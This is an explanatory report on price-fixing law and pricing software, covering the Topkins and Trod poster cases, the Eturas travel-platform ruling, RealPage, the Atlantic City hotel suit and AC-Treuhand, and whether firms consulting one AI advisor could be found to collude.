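# Price-fixing through shared algorithms, and whether coordination through one AI advisor would be caught or unlawful

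## What price-fixing law forbids and how software comes into it

Price-fixing is an agreement between competing sellers about what they will charge. It is illegal under competition law in the United States and the European Union, and in the United States individuals who take part can go to prison. Price-fixers used to need a meeting or a telephone call. Since the 2010s, competition authorities have also acted against sellers who coordinated through software, including poster sellers on Amazon, travel agencies in Lithuania and large American landlords. Competing firms could now also ask the same general-purpose AI system, an AI advisor, about prices and strategy without ever contacting one another.

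Whether anyone would notice such coordination is a separate question from whether it is unlawful. A cartel (a group of competitors who fix prices) can break the law for years without outsiders knowing, and prices can look coordinated even when no seller has broken any law. In the landlords' case, the news organisation ProPublica showed in 2022 that the software company RealPage was helping landlords decide rents in a way that legal experts thought could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The US Justice Department did not sue RealPage until August 2024.

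### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade among the states. A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Under Section 4, the government can also bring a civil suit asking a court to stop the violation. Customers who paid too much can sue as well.

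The Supreme Court decided early on that Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only unreasonable restraints of trade. Read literally, it would outlaw ordinary business, because every contract restrains trade a little. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviews this history at the start of *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), its ruling on hotel prices in Atlantic City. A plaintiff has to show that the defendants had an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

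Courts define "agreement" broadly, as a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and also call it concerted action. No signed document is required. Direct evidence, such as an incriminating e-mail, rarely reaches people outside the conspiracy, so plaintiffs may prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence alone.

Courts judge most restraints under the rule of reason, which means they study the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits the defendants claim. Under the per se rule, courts skip this weighing and condemn a few kinds of agreement that almost always raise prices or cut output. The standard example is an agreement between competitors to fix prices. Defendants in a per se case cannot defend themselves by arguing that their prices were fair or that some of them strayed from the agreed price. As the Supreme Court put it, in a phrase the Third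 Circuit repeated, "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon". Exchanging information with a competitor is not illegal per se, but it can help support an inference that the firms also agreed on prices.

Which standard applies to shared pricing software remains unsettled. The law firm Paul Weiss, in an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, finds that courts differ and that they have been more receptive to claims about pooled confidential data and specific price recommendations than to claims about public information or a company's own data. The standard also affects who might go to prison. The law firm Kelley Drye's client note *McDonald's AI Pricing Lawsuit Highlights Growing Antitrust Risk* (2026) quotes Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said that the door to the per se rule "and therefore to criminal enforcement, is open" for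 competitors who use one pricing tool on the understanding that their private data will help to set each other's prices.

The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Price fixing is the first example it lists. Paragraph 3 allows an exemption for arrangements that improve production or distribution, give consumers a fair share of the gain, impose no unnecessary restrictions and do not eliminate competition. Under its wording, firms can seek the exemption for any agreement, even one on prices, but they must prove that they qualify. The American per se rule allows no such defense.

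A concerted practice is coordination short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the test in a 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. The firms must have concerted with each other and then acted on the market as a result. The test rests on the principle that each firm must decide its own commercial policy. A firm may not use direct or indirect contact to influence a competitor's conduct or reveal its own plans, if the object or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition. Once the authority has shown that firms concerted, the court presumes that those still active in the market took account of what they learned from each other. European law therefore requires some form of contact between firms, but not a shared commitment.

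The three best-known software cases took different procedural routes. Topkins was a criminal prosecution. According to the Justice Department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, David Topkins, a former executive of an online poster seller, agreed to plead guilty to one felony charge and pay a $20,000 fine. Eturas, named after the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system, began with administrative fines imposed by Lithuania's Competition Council. The travel agencies challenged the fines in the Lithuanian courts, and the Supreme Administrative Court referred questions of law to the Court of Justice. RealPage was a civil suit in which the government sought changes in the company's conduct. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement that the two sides proposed in November 2025. Only Eturas produced a high court's answer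 to a disputed question of law. The case against Topkins ended in a plea and the government's case against RealPage ended in a settlement, so neither tested the government's theory at trial.

### Two sellers and a price of 55

An invented example shows what price-fixers gain and why they find it hard to keep. Two sellers offer similar goods, and each unit costs its seller 10. In a week each sells

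100 − 2 × its own price + the rival's price

units. A seller who adds 1 to its price loses two sales, and it gains one sale when the rival adds 1. Its weekly profit is (p − 10) × (100 − 2p + r), where p is its own price and r the rival's. For any given r, that profit is highest at p = 30 + r/4.

If the sellers compete, each charges its most profitable price given the other's, which is 30 plus a quarter of the other's price. Both do this only when p = 30 + p/4, so each charges 40. If they choose one price together, each sells 100 − p units and earns a profit of (p − 10) × (100 − p), which is highest at a price of 55. But a seller who expects its rival to stay at 55 earns more by charging 30 + 55/4, or 43.75.

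| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Both collude | 55 | 55 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| A undercuts B | 43.75 | 55 | about 2,278 | about 1,519 |
| A raises its price alone | 55 | 40 | 1,350 | 2,250 |

Collusion raises each seller's profit by an eighth. Buyers pay 55 instead of 40, and each seller sells 45 units a week instead of 60.

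The bottom row of the table shows why a cartel needs communication. A seller who moves to 55 while its rival stays at 40 loses 450 a week, while the rival gains. Neither seller wants to raise its price first without assurance that the other will follow. They also have to agree on a price, and 55 is not an obvious choice for two sellers who do not know each other's costs.

Once both charge 55, each has a reason to cheat. Undercutting brings in about 253 extra each week until the rival reacts. Suppose the rival goes back to 40 permanently once it notices. The cheat then earns 1,800 a week instead of 2,025, a loss of 225. If the rival notices after one week, two weeks of restored competition more than cancel the gain. If the rival takes ten weeks, the cheat has gained about 2,531, and the punishment must last into its twelfth week to leave the cheat worse off than if it had kept to the agreement.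 A cartel therefore depends on monitoring, to find price cuts quickly, and on punishment, to make them unprofitable. It can fail if monitoring is slow, even when every member is willing to retaliate.

### Why similar prices are not enough

Now suppose the sellers compete without colluding, and their materials become more expensive, so that each unit costs 20. Each seller works out its best price again, alone, and both arrive at about 46.67. A customer would see two rivals raise their prices by the same amount at the same time. A law against similar prices would punish both sellers for reacting sensibly to the same cost increase.

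American courts call this parallel conduct, and it is lawful if each competitor decided for itself. A plaintiff who has no direct evidence of an agreement must allege parallel conduct together with "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. The Third Circuit lists three types but allows for others: evidence that the defendant had a motive to conspire, evidence that it acted against its own interests in a way that would be irrational in a competitive market, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as signs that the firms exchanged assurances or adopted a common plan.

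Charging 55 when a rival charges 40 is against a seller's own interest, and makes sense only if the seller has reason to think the rival will charge 55 too. The Atlantic City case depended partly on this kind of reasoning. Casino hotels have an extra motive to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. Hotel guests who sued alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 percent while room revenue rose by about 22 percent, and that the hotels did not cut rates to win guests back. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion. But they were deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, and at that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

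When a market has few sellers, motive and action against self-interest carry less weight, and evidence of contact matters most. In the two-seller market, each seller can watch the other and work out that a price cut will bring retaliation. Both might keep their price at 55 for that reason alone, without any contact or promise. Economists call this tacit collusion, and Section 1 does not prohibit it. The Third Circuit has acknowledged that in such markets the first two plus factors may only restate the fact that the firms depend on one another.

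Courts face the same problem in cases without software. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let a suit go forward against twelve makers of containerboard, the material used to make cardboard boxes. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers' Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes the suit's claims that the defendants raised prices in parallel at least seven times from November 2020, adding about 30 percent, and that they held 85 percent or more of the market and met at trade associations. The makers attributed the increases to the higher cost of old cardboard and to higher demand during the pandemic. The judge nevertheless found an agreement plausible for six of the seven rounds. She was most persuaded by an increase of $50 a ton, which the makers allegedly put into effect on the same day after two and a half years without any industry-wide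 rise. A shared cost shock can explain why rivals raise prices together, but it explains less well why they choose the same day and the same amount after so long a pause.

European courts may also infer collusion from circumstantial evidence. The judgment on EU Law Radar allows proof from a number of coincidences and indications that, taken together and without another plausible explanation, point to an infringement. Under both systems, a firm's best defence is often another plausible explanation for the prices.

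### What software can supply

A pricing algorithm is a set of rules that turns data about costs, demand or competitors into a price. The Third Circuit observed that gaps in communication and the cost of ensuring compliance may have hindered collusion in the past, and that pricing algorithms can now close those gaps. In the two-seller example, a shared service could calculate the price of 55 and send it to both sellers, who would not need to discuss it or even know how the service calculated it. A program that checks the rival's price all day also removes most of the delay that a cheating seller relies on. If the rival's program responds to a price cut within a day, the cheating seller gains about 36 and then loses about 32 a day. The same program can carry out the punishment by returning to 40, without a meeting at which someone might lose their nerve.

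Better data can also make a cartel harder to sustain. The Third Circuit's footnotes cite a 2019 paper by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts increase each firm's temptation to undercut when customers are likely to pay high prices. A seller who can predict a profitable week knows when undercutting would earn the most. Whether an algorithm helps sustain high prices or undermines them therefore depends on what it predicts and how fast rivals can respond.

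Two sellers may independently buy the same price-matching program and have no understanding with each other, and the software's speed alone does not create a shared commitment. When competitors coordinate through a common partner, lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Even then, an American court applying the per se rule looks for an agreement among the competitors themselves. The data the software receives and who makes the final pricing decision help show whether such an agreement exists.

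### Repricing tools, revenue-management software and AI advisors

A repricing tool changes one seller's prices, typically in an online marketplace, using that seller's own costs and stock and competitors' public prices. The seller chooses a rule in advance, such as "stay just below the cheapest rival, but never go under 12", and the tool applies it many times a day without anyone approving each change. Since the tool passes no confidential information between rivals, an unlawful agreement has to come from outside it. According to the charge against Topkins, he and other sellers had agreed to fix prices, and they adopted algorithms and wrote code to carry out the agreement.

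Hotels and landlords use revenue-management software to forecast demand and recommend a price for each room or apartment. The software may use much more than public prices. According to the Justice Department, two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, used rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections from competing landlords. A third product, LRO, relied on whatever data the landlord typed in, so the source of the data, which matters most, can differ even among one company's products. Rivals' data can enter during training, when the developer uses past data to build the model that predicts demand, or at runtime, when the finished model recommends a price for a particular building. Using competitors' current private data is most troubling at runtime, because it directly affects the price recommended that day. Data used in training can still shape how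 the model responds to a market.

Customers of such software usually keep the right to refuse a recommendation, but how freely they can use that right varies. The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that the hotels accepted the recommended rates 90 percent of the time, that departing from them required a special override, and that the software company scored each hotel on how often it did so. The hotels' formal authority over prices did not persuade the judges to dismiss the suit, though they accepted that it might well have failed if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations. McDonald's faces a similar dispute. A customer alleged in October 2026 that the company's menu-pricing tool draws on sales data that competing franchisees would not normally share, and that the company presses franchisees to use it. Kelley Drye reports that McDonald's replied that its tools are optional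 and that franchisees set the prices.

An AI advisor is a general-purpose system that several competing firms consult. It answers from its training and whatever each firm's staff type or upload, which could be a public price list or next year's confidential strategy, rather than from a fixed feed of prices or leases. Whether one firm's secrets influence another firm's answers depends on what the provider stores, what it reuses for training, and which records the system can search when it answers. The system's advice can extend well beyond price, to whether a firm should close a plant, enter a region or leave a rival's customers alone. A manager usually makes the final decision and may rewrite the advice first, in which case there may be no record of how often the firm accepted or overrode it. If a firm lets the system change prices directly, the system works more like a repricing tool, and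 the firm's decision is to give it that permission.

Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential pricing strategy from every firm in a market and then tell them all how to price. She reasoned that if Bob may not do it, an algorithm probably may not either. The Third Circuit adopted her comparison in the Atlantic City case. It also took seriously a warning from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, which asked whether petrol stations break the law by using Excel with the same pricing formulas. The judges answered that the hotels' alleged conduct went well beyond using identical formulas, because the software pooled the hotels' private data and returned it to them as recommended prices. An AI advisor could resemble either Bob or the spreadsheet, depending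 on whether it carries information from one client to another, and its clients may not know whether it does.

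## Software carrying out an express agreement: the Topkins case

David Topkins was Director of Trend at an Emeryville, California, company that sold posters, prints and framed art, and that prosecutors identified only as Company A. It sold posters through sites including Amazon Marketplace, where outside sellers list goods on Amazon's website and control their own prices. Topkins admitted that between September 2013 and January 2014 he and people at rival firms fixed the prices of some of those posters. When the Justice Department's Antitrust Division announced the charge in April 2015, its spokesman Bill Baer called the case the division's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at e-commerce.

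### What the sellers decided and what the code did

The U.S. Department of Justice set out the order of events in its *Information* (2015), a criminal charge that prosecutors file without a grand jury. Topkins and his co-conspirators first discussed the prices of particular posters with other poster firms and agreed to fix and raise them. They then agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms for those posters so that their prices would change together. Topkins wrote code that set Company A's pricing software to follow the agreement.

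Baer spoke of "complex pricing algorithms", but the software that prosecutors described in the charge was an ordinary commercial repricing tool.

After the code was running, the participants still exchanged and discussed information about prices and sales, partly to enforce the agreement and partly to check that the algorithms were working as intended.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), Topkins admitted the discussions, the agreement on prices and the plan to adopt algorithms. The admitted facts do not include the code he wrote. Prosecutors had to prove that the conspiracy existed, that Topkins knowingly joined it, and that it occurred in or affected interstate commerce. None of these elements depended on the code, so he would have committed the same crime if he had changed each price by hand.

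Topkins and prosecutors agreed that the conspiracy had affected $575,000 of sales. Federal sentencing guidelines set the fine at 1 to 5 percent of that figure but no lower than $20,000, which gave a range of $20,000 to $28,750. Prosecutors promised to recommend the minimum. The guideline range for prison was 6 to 12 months. Topkins agreed to cooperate with the wider investigation, and prosecutors agreed to ask for a lighter sentence if his help proved substantial. The judge did not have to follow either side's recommendation.

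### The charges against Trod and Daniel Aston

In August 2015 a federal grand jury charged Trod Limited and its director and part owner, Daniel Aston. Trod was based in Birmingham, England, and sold on Amazon as Buy 4 Less. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) covers the same months as the charge against Topkins and describes the same steps: conversations, an agreement on prices, and an agreement on algorithms. According to the Department, the sellers wanted online shoppers to find the same price for the same product. A shopper comparing two sellers of one poster would then save no money by switching.

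Trod pleaded guilty on 11 August 2016. Aston remained a fugitive until his arrest in Spain in May 2018. He spent more than five months in Spanish custody before he agreed to face the charge in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2019 that he had pleaded guilty and received a six-month sentence.

### How Trod and GB eye set their repricing rules

The day after Trod's guilty plea, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued a decision about Trod's conduct on Amazon's British site, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames*. The published decision, *Case 50223* (2016), quotes the sellers' e-mails at length and shows how such a scheme works from day to day. From March 2011 to July 2015, Trod and GB eye, a Sheffield poster producer, had a deal not to undercut each other on posters and frames that both sold on Amazon UK. The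 deal applied only where no other seller was cheaper.

GB eye supplied posters to Trod and, from about 2010, also competed with it on Amazon. Trod was GB eye's largest independent online customer and complained loudly about being undercut. The GB eye employee who ran online sales first tried cutting prices less aggressively, but orders fell from 416 one Monday to 231 the next. He and a senior manager at Trod then agreed that neither firm would undercut the other. The GB eye employee told his colleagues that the plan was to charge the same price wherever possible, "put prices up and share the sales".

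The start of the deal shows why neither seller wants to raise its price first. GB eye raised its prices on a list of posters overnight, to £3.94 or to 25p below the next cheapest seller. By morning Trod had raised its prices too, but they were still below GB eye's. GB eye's employee lowered about five prices to see whether Trod's repricing software was still on, and it undercut him again. He refused to raise any more prices until Trod stopped undercutting him. Trod's manager complained that GB eye had not raised the prices of its bestsellers and said he had been right not to trust it. Later that day he found that his software had failed to save GB eye on its list of sellers to ignore. He added GB eye again, and by the next morning most of Trod's prices had changed.

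GB eye tested the deal by hand on 30 products, but its range appeared in about 16,000 Amazon listings. Its employee had learned about repricing software from Trod's manager, and he bought a program from a different supplier. The program went live on 14 April 2011, and that afternoon he reported that GB eye's price matched Trod's on 99 percent of its listings.

GB eye's program normally undercut the cheapest competitor, at first by 25p, but never went below a minimum price that GB eye set. The exception for Trod was called rule 55. It made the program match the cheapest seller's price instead of undercutting it if GB eye had entered that seller's Amazon identification number, and GB eye had entered Trod's. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody was cheaper, GB eye also charged £3.99. If a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye's program went 25p lower, to £3.50, which the deal allowed even though it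 was below Trod's price.

Trod's program adjusted prices every 15 minutes. It also normally undercut competitors, but it left sellers on the ignore list out of the comparison. When GB eye was the only other seller of a poster, Trod's program had no price to undercut and could charge the maximum Trod had set. GB eye's program then matched Trod's price, up to its own maximum, so together the two programs kept prices high.

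People still had to decide how high the prices could go. In June 2011 Trod's manager complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap and told GB eye's employee that Trod's maximum was £5.09 including shipping. If GB eye's maximum was lower, its program could not match Trod's highest prices. The employee pointed out that the recommended retail price was only £1.99, but said he was happy to raise his maximum anyway.

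### What the firms did when the software failed

In August 2012 Amazon changed the data it made available to outside programs, and GB eye's program could no longer read sellers' identification numbers. Without them, the program could not recognise Trod, so it went back to undercutting Trod's prices. Trod's manager complained and sent examples. GB eye's employee explained the fault and told him that technicians were looking for a way around it.

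The two men argued about undercutting for weeks. GB eye's employee asked for screenshots, because the prices matched whenever he checked. He suspected that his program was reacting to other sellers faster than Trod's, so GB eye's prices would be lower until Trod's program caught up. On 29 September Trod's manager wrote that he would "presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list". Trod's program then started competing with GB eye again. Later that day the manager wrote that prices were collapsing.

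Trod responded with the same punishment as in the two-seller example. GB eye's employee replied that he had no reason to upset the balance, since he knew Trod would retaliate by undercutting him and taking sales. But the threat of retaliation could not prevent a software fault. Trod's manager could see that GB eye's price was lower, but not whether a person had chosen it, so the two men had to write to each other to find out and to avoid a price war neither wanted.

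In October GB eye's employee found a temporary solution. He set his program to match the cheapest seller, whoever it was, and never to undercut anyone. He expected to lose sales to other sellers, but he could be sure he wouldn't undercut Trod.

The software suppliers also helped keep the deal working. In February 2012 Trod's manager sent his supplier examples of posters on which the program was failing to ignore GB eye, and the supplier corrected the settings that day. GB eye's supplier had helped set up rule 55 and deal with a fault that raised prices to GB eye's maximum instead of matching Trod's. The CMA considered investigating whether GB eye's supplier had facilitated the agreement, but decided this was not a priority. It therefore made no finding on whether a company that sets up such a rule for a customer shares responsibility for the cartel.

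The CMA obtained e-mails about the deal, but none from between September 2013 and March 2015. GB eye's employee suggested that gaps like this could mean everything was working as planned. The software could carry out the agreement for a year and a half without new messages, but the e-mails from 2011 still showed how the deal had begun.

### The British penalties

The CMA fined Trod £163,371. GB eye, which had reported the cartel, received immunity and paid nothing.

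The CMA started with 26 percent of Trod's relevant sales, on a scale that runs up to 30 percent. The figure was high partly because automated repricing had made it harder for either firm to cheat on the deal. In the firms' favour, both could still compete with other sellers, and with each other when another seller was cheaper. The CMA multiplied the result by 4.25 for the length of the infringement, added 15 percent because senior management had taken part, and took off 5 percent for cooperation. It then reduced the penalty to £204,214, because the full amount would have far exceeded Trod's annual profit. A settlement discount produced the final fine, by which time Trod had stopped trading.

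### Why the legal question was easy

In both countries, people agreed on prices before they used software to carry out the agreement. Topkins admitted that he and his competitors had discussed prices and agreed on them. Trod and GB eye had written to each other about their deal, and GB eye's employee had described it to his colleagues. Neither authority had to infer an agreement from similar prices, so the difficult question of what counts as a plus factor did not arise.

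The authorities did not have to measure the harm either. The per se rule applied in the United States, and British law has a similar rule for restrictions "by object", meaning agreements that are harmful by their nature. The CMA put the deal between Trod and GB eye in that category. It accepted that GB eye had wanted to keep an important customer happy, but this legitimate aim does not excuse an agreement that also restricts competition on price.

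The outcome could have been different if the sellers had never communicated. Suppose GB eye's employee notices that Trod retaliates whenever he undercuts it, and enters Trod's number under rule 55 for that reason alone. Trod's manager reasons the same way and puts GB eye on his ignore list. The settings and prices could be the same as in the real case, and an investigator who had only the code could not tell the two situations apart. But the firms would have had no contact and made no agreement, so this would probably be lawful parallel conduct under both American and European law.

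The poster cases also do not settle what happens when competitors rely on the same tool. Trod and GB eye used separate programs that compared public Amazon prices, and each firm's staff chose the rules. The programs did not pass confidential data between the firms or advise them on what to charge. The companion cases did not go to trial either. Trod and Aston pleaded guilty, as Topkins had, and Trod admitted the infringement in Britain.

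### Later criminal cases

Prosecutors have since brought another criminal price-fixing case about Amazon Marketplace. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals and Four Companies Indicted for Price Fixing* announced charges by a federal grand jury in Tennessee over DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The alleged conspiracy ran from October 2016 to October 2019, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Indicts 4 Companies For Price Fixing DVDs & Blu-Ray Discs*, which quotes an official calling the indictment the fifth charge in the investigation. As in the poster case, the defendants sold on Amazon, but this does not show that an algorithm carried out their alleged agreement, because sellers there can agree on prices and enter them by hand.

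Topkins's guilty plea would do little to help prosecutors in a criminal case against competitors who pool private data in one pricing tool, the kind of case the Justice Department official had in mind in 2026. Topkins admitted agreeing on prices directly with his competitors, but users of a shared tool may never have discussed prices with each other.

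## A platform's message to its users: the Eturas ruling

In 2012 Lithuania's Competition Council found that 30 travel agencies had coordinated their discounts without direct contact with one another. They all used the same online booking system, whose administrator had sent out a message announcing a limit on discounts and then programmed the limit into the system. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had to decide whether an agency that received such a message and did nothing had joined a concerted practice.

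### Two days in August 2009

The company Eturas owned and ran the E-TURAS booking system. Travel agencies bought a licence and used the system to sell package tours on their own websites, in a uniform layout that Eturas designed. The licence did not allow Eturas to change the agencies' prices. Each agency had an account with a mailbox that worked like e-mail, so someone had to open a message before reading it. The judgment, which EU Law Radar reproduces, places the message in August 2009, but Lexgo's *Court of Justice clarified the concept of a concerted practice* places it in August 2012, two months after the Competition Council had announced its fines.

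On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas sent several agencies, or at least one, an e-mail entitled "Vote", asking whether to reduce the online discount from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. At 12:20 on 27 August the system's administrator wrote to at least two agencies through the internal mailbox. The administrator said that, after considering the agencies' "statements, proposals and wishes", Eturas would allow online discounts of between 0 and 3 percent. From 2 p.m., the system would automatically cut any higher discount to 3 percent. The administrator wrote that the cap would help to "preserve the amount of the commission and to normalise the conditions of competition", and that agencies that had advertised other discounts should correct their advertisements.

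Eight agencies' websites then advertised a 3 percent discount, and a window showing the discount appeared when a customer made a booking. Agencies could still give customers more than 3 percent, but only by taking extra technical steps.

Reducing a discount by one percentage point can matter a great deal to an agency. Suppose a tour costs 1,000 litas, the Lithuanian currency at the time, and the agency earns a commission of 100. If the agency funds a 4 percent discount from its commission, it keeps 60 litas. With a 3 percent discount, it keeps 70. The smaller discount raises the customer's price by about 1 percent and the agency's earnings by a sixth. The Lithuanian Competition Council (2012) considered discounts essentially the only way these agencies competed on price.

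The message also solved a problem that Trod and GB eye had faced, which was that neither poster seller wanted to raise its prices first. Eturas set the same discount cap and start time for all the travel agencies, and its software applied the cap.

The Competition Council opened its investigation in 2010, after one of the agencies, 700LT, reported the coordination. It found that the infringement had lasted from 27 August 2009 to the end of March 2010. The Council gave 700LT immunity and fined Eturas and the other 29 agencies a total of 5,433,000 litas, about €1.57 million. The fines ranged from 1,900 litas for Grand Voyage to 2,090,700 for Megaturas. Eturas, which the Council called the initiator, was fined only 51,100 litas, less than 1 percent of the total.

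### The argument about silence

Eturas and many of the agencies went to court. In April 2013 the Vilnius District Administrative Court reduced the fines to 2,320,979 litas in total, a cut of 57 percent according to Raidla Lejins & Norcous' *Competition Law News* (2023). Both sides appealed to Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court.

The agencies argued that Eturas had acted on its own and that they were not responsible for its decision. Some said they had never received or read the message, because the system brought in only a small part of their turnover. They said they had kept using it because no other system was available and building their own would have cost too much. They also pointed out that they could still give loyalty discounts to individual customers.

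The Competition Council replied that the system had made meetings unnecessary. E-TURAS worked the same way for every agency, and customers and competitors could easily recognise it on an agency's website and see the discounts there. Each agency could therefore expect the others to limit their discounts to 3 percent. In the Council's view, an agency that did not object had agreed, and a careful business could not ignore messages about a tool it used for sales.

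The Lithuanian judges had doubts about this reasoning. The main evidence was an assumption that the agencies had read the message, or should have read it, and had understood what would follow. Some agencies denied knowing about the message. Others had sold their first tour through E-TURAS only after the cap was in place, or had never sold one. But the agencies knew or should have known that competitors used the same system, and some admitted knowing what the message said. In January 2014 the judges suspended the case and asked the Court of Justice whether staying silent was enough to make an agency liable.

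### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court answered on 21 January 2016, starting from its earlier rulings on cartel meetings. Under those rulings, a firm that attends a meeting where competitors make an unlawful agreement, and does not clearly oppose it, can be liable even if its representative never speaks. Silent approval encourages the others to continue and makes the cartel harder to discover. But a firm at a meeting can hear what the others propose, while an agency might not have read a message in its mailbox. The Court therefore had to address whether the agencies knew what the message said before it could apply the same reasoning to them.

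The authority has to prove an infringement, and national law determines how much evidence it needs to show that an agency knew what the message said. National rules may not treat EU claims less favourably than similar domestic ones, or make it impossible or excessively difficult to enforce EU competition law. The presumption of innocence also protects the agencies, so a court may not conclude that an agency ought to have known what it said merely because Eturas sent the message.

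A court may, however, presume that an agency knew the content from the day Eturas sent the message, if other "objective and consistent indicia" (pieces of circumstantial evidence) support this. The agency must then have a chance to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that it did not receive the message, did not look at that section of the system, or looked only some time later. The Court warned national judges not to demand excessive or unrealistic steps from the agency to prove this.

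If an agency knew about the message, a court may presume that it tacitly assented to the plan and so coordinated with the others. If the agency stayed active in the market, the court also presumes, as in any concerted practice, that the plan influenced its conduct. If the authority cannot show that the agency knew, the software's 3 percent cap on discounts is not enough to establish that the agency joined a concerted practice. The authority then needs other objective and consistent evidence that the agency tacitly assented.

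An agency that knew about the message can still escape liability by showing that it reported the practice to the authorities or publicly distanced itself from it. Public distancing normally means telling the other participants that it rejects the plan. E-TURAS users could not tell the others because they did not know who else had received the message, so the Court allowed national judges to accept a clear and express objection sent to the system's administrator. Because there had been no meeting, an agency could also use other evidence, such as systematic discounts above 3 percent, to rebut the presumption that the plan had influenced its conduct. An occasional loyalty discount would probably not be systematic enough.

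So the Court accepted part of the agencies' objection. Silence is weak evidence against an agency that may never have read the message, but stronger evidence against one that had. The message said that the cap reflected the agencies' own wishes and would apply to users of the system within two hours. An agency that read it and kept selling had good reason to expect its rivals to be under the same cap. Even an agency with no other booking system could write to Eturas and object.

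The comparison with a meeting is imperfect, however. People at a meeting can see that nobody objects and can rely on each other's silence, but an E-TURAS user could not tell which competitors had opened the message. The Court made distancing easier for this reason, but did not explain how an agency's silence could reassure competitors who did not know it had received anything. The Council's point about the websites explains this better, because competitors could see the discounts there. Under the American per se rule, liability would also have required an agreement among the agencies.

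The ruling also puts an agency that never opens its messages in a better position than one that reads them and does nothing. The Court did not discuss agencies that deliberately leave their messages unopened. In *Eturas*, Lawrance and Linsner (2017) advised businesses to monitor their platforms' messages and warned that deliberately not reading them might not protect a business from liability.

### Which agencies the Lithuanian court cleared

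The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania gave its final ruling on 2 May 2016, after examining the evidence against each agency separately. According to the court's *SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case* (2016), the judges checked whether an agency had admitted knowing about the cap while it applied. Without an admission, they looked for other signs of knowledge, such as the agency reducing a discount after learning about the cap. If an agency knew, they then checked whether it had withdrawn from the practice, for example by systematically giving additional discounts.

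The judges upheld the finding against agencies that knew about the cap and did not oppose it. They cancelled the fines of agencies that had opposed it, and of agencies whose knowledge the Council had failed to prove. TopTravel, which had faced a fine of 138,900 litas, was among those that had opposed it. Its lawyers, Sulija Partners (2016), report that its director explicitly objected to limiting discounts and ended the contract with Eturas. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a clear objection to the administrator could have been enough, even if TopTravel had kept using the system.

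Eturas remained liable because it had arranged the cap and introduced it into the system. The judges found no mitigating circumstances and increased some of the fines that the lower court had reduced. The Lithuanian Competition Council welcomed the ruling as support for its decision, although several of the agencies it had fined were cleared.

Some agencies had admitted that they knew of the message, so the case gives limited guidance for one in which nobody admits it. Lawrance and Linsner note that it is still unclear which objective and consistent indicia are enough to show knowledge. A platform's records of who opened a message, and when, would be obvious evidence.

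In May 2020 the Lithuanian Competition Council warned travel agencies again, after some had asked tour organisers to ban discounts in their contracts.

### AC-Treuhand: a consultancy that helped run a cartel

The Competition Council accepted that Eturas was not active in the market where the agencies competed. Three months before the Eturas judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union had decided in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) that a company outside a market can still be liable for a cartel in it. The case concerned a Zurich consultancy that had worked for producers of heat stabilisers, a type of chemical additive. The producers fixed prices, shared out markets and customers, and exchanged sensitive information.

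AC-Treuhand organised meetings for the producers and took an active part in them. It collected sales data and gave them to the producers, offered to mediate when they quarrelled, and encouraged them to compromise. The producers paid it for this work. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that AC-Treuhand had taken part in two cartels from December 1993 until 2000 and fined it €174,000 for each.

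The consultancy AC-Treuhand argued that a cartel consists of competitors who give up their freedom to compete, and that it had no such freedom to give up because it did not sell stabilisers. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Nils Wahl, took a similar view. According to LexBlog's summary of his opinion, AC-Treuhand put no competitive pressure on the producers, so Article 101 could not apply to its conduct.

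The Court disagreed, because nothing in the wording of Article 101 limits the prohibition to firms active in the affected market, and such a limit would let outsiders help cartels without consequence. It applied the test it already used for cartel members. The Commission must show that the firm intended to contribute by its own conduct to the participants' common objectives. It must also show that the firm knew what the others were planning or doing in pursuit of those objectives, or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk.

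AC-Treuhand met the test because the purpose of its services was to help the producers achieve their anticompetitive aims, and it knew this. The Court refused to treat its work as "mere peripheral services". A hotel that rented the producers a meeting room with no reason to suspect them would not meet the test.

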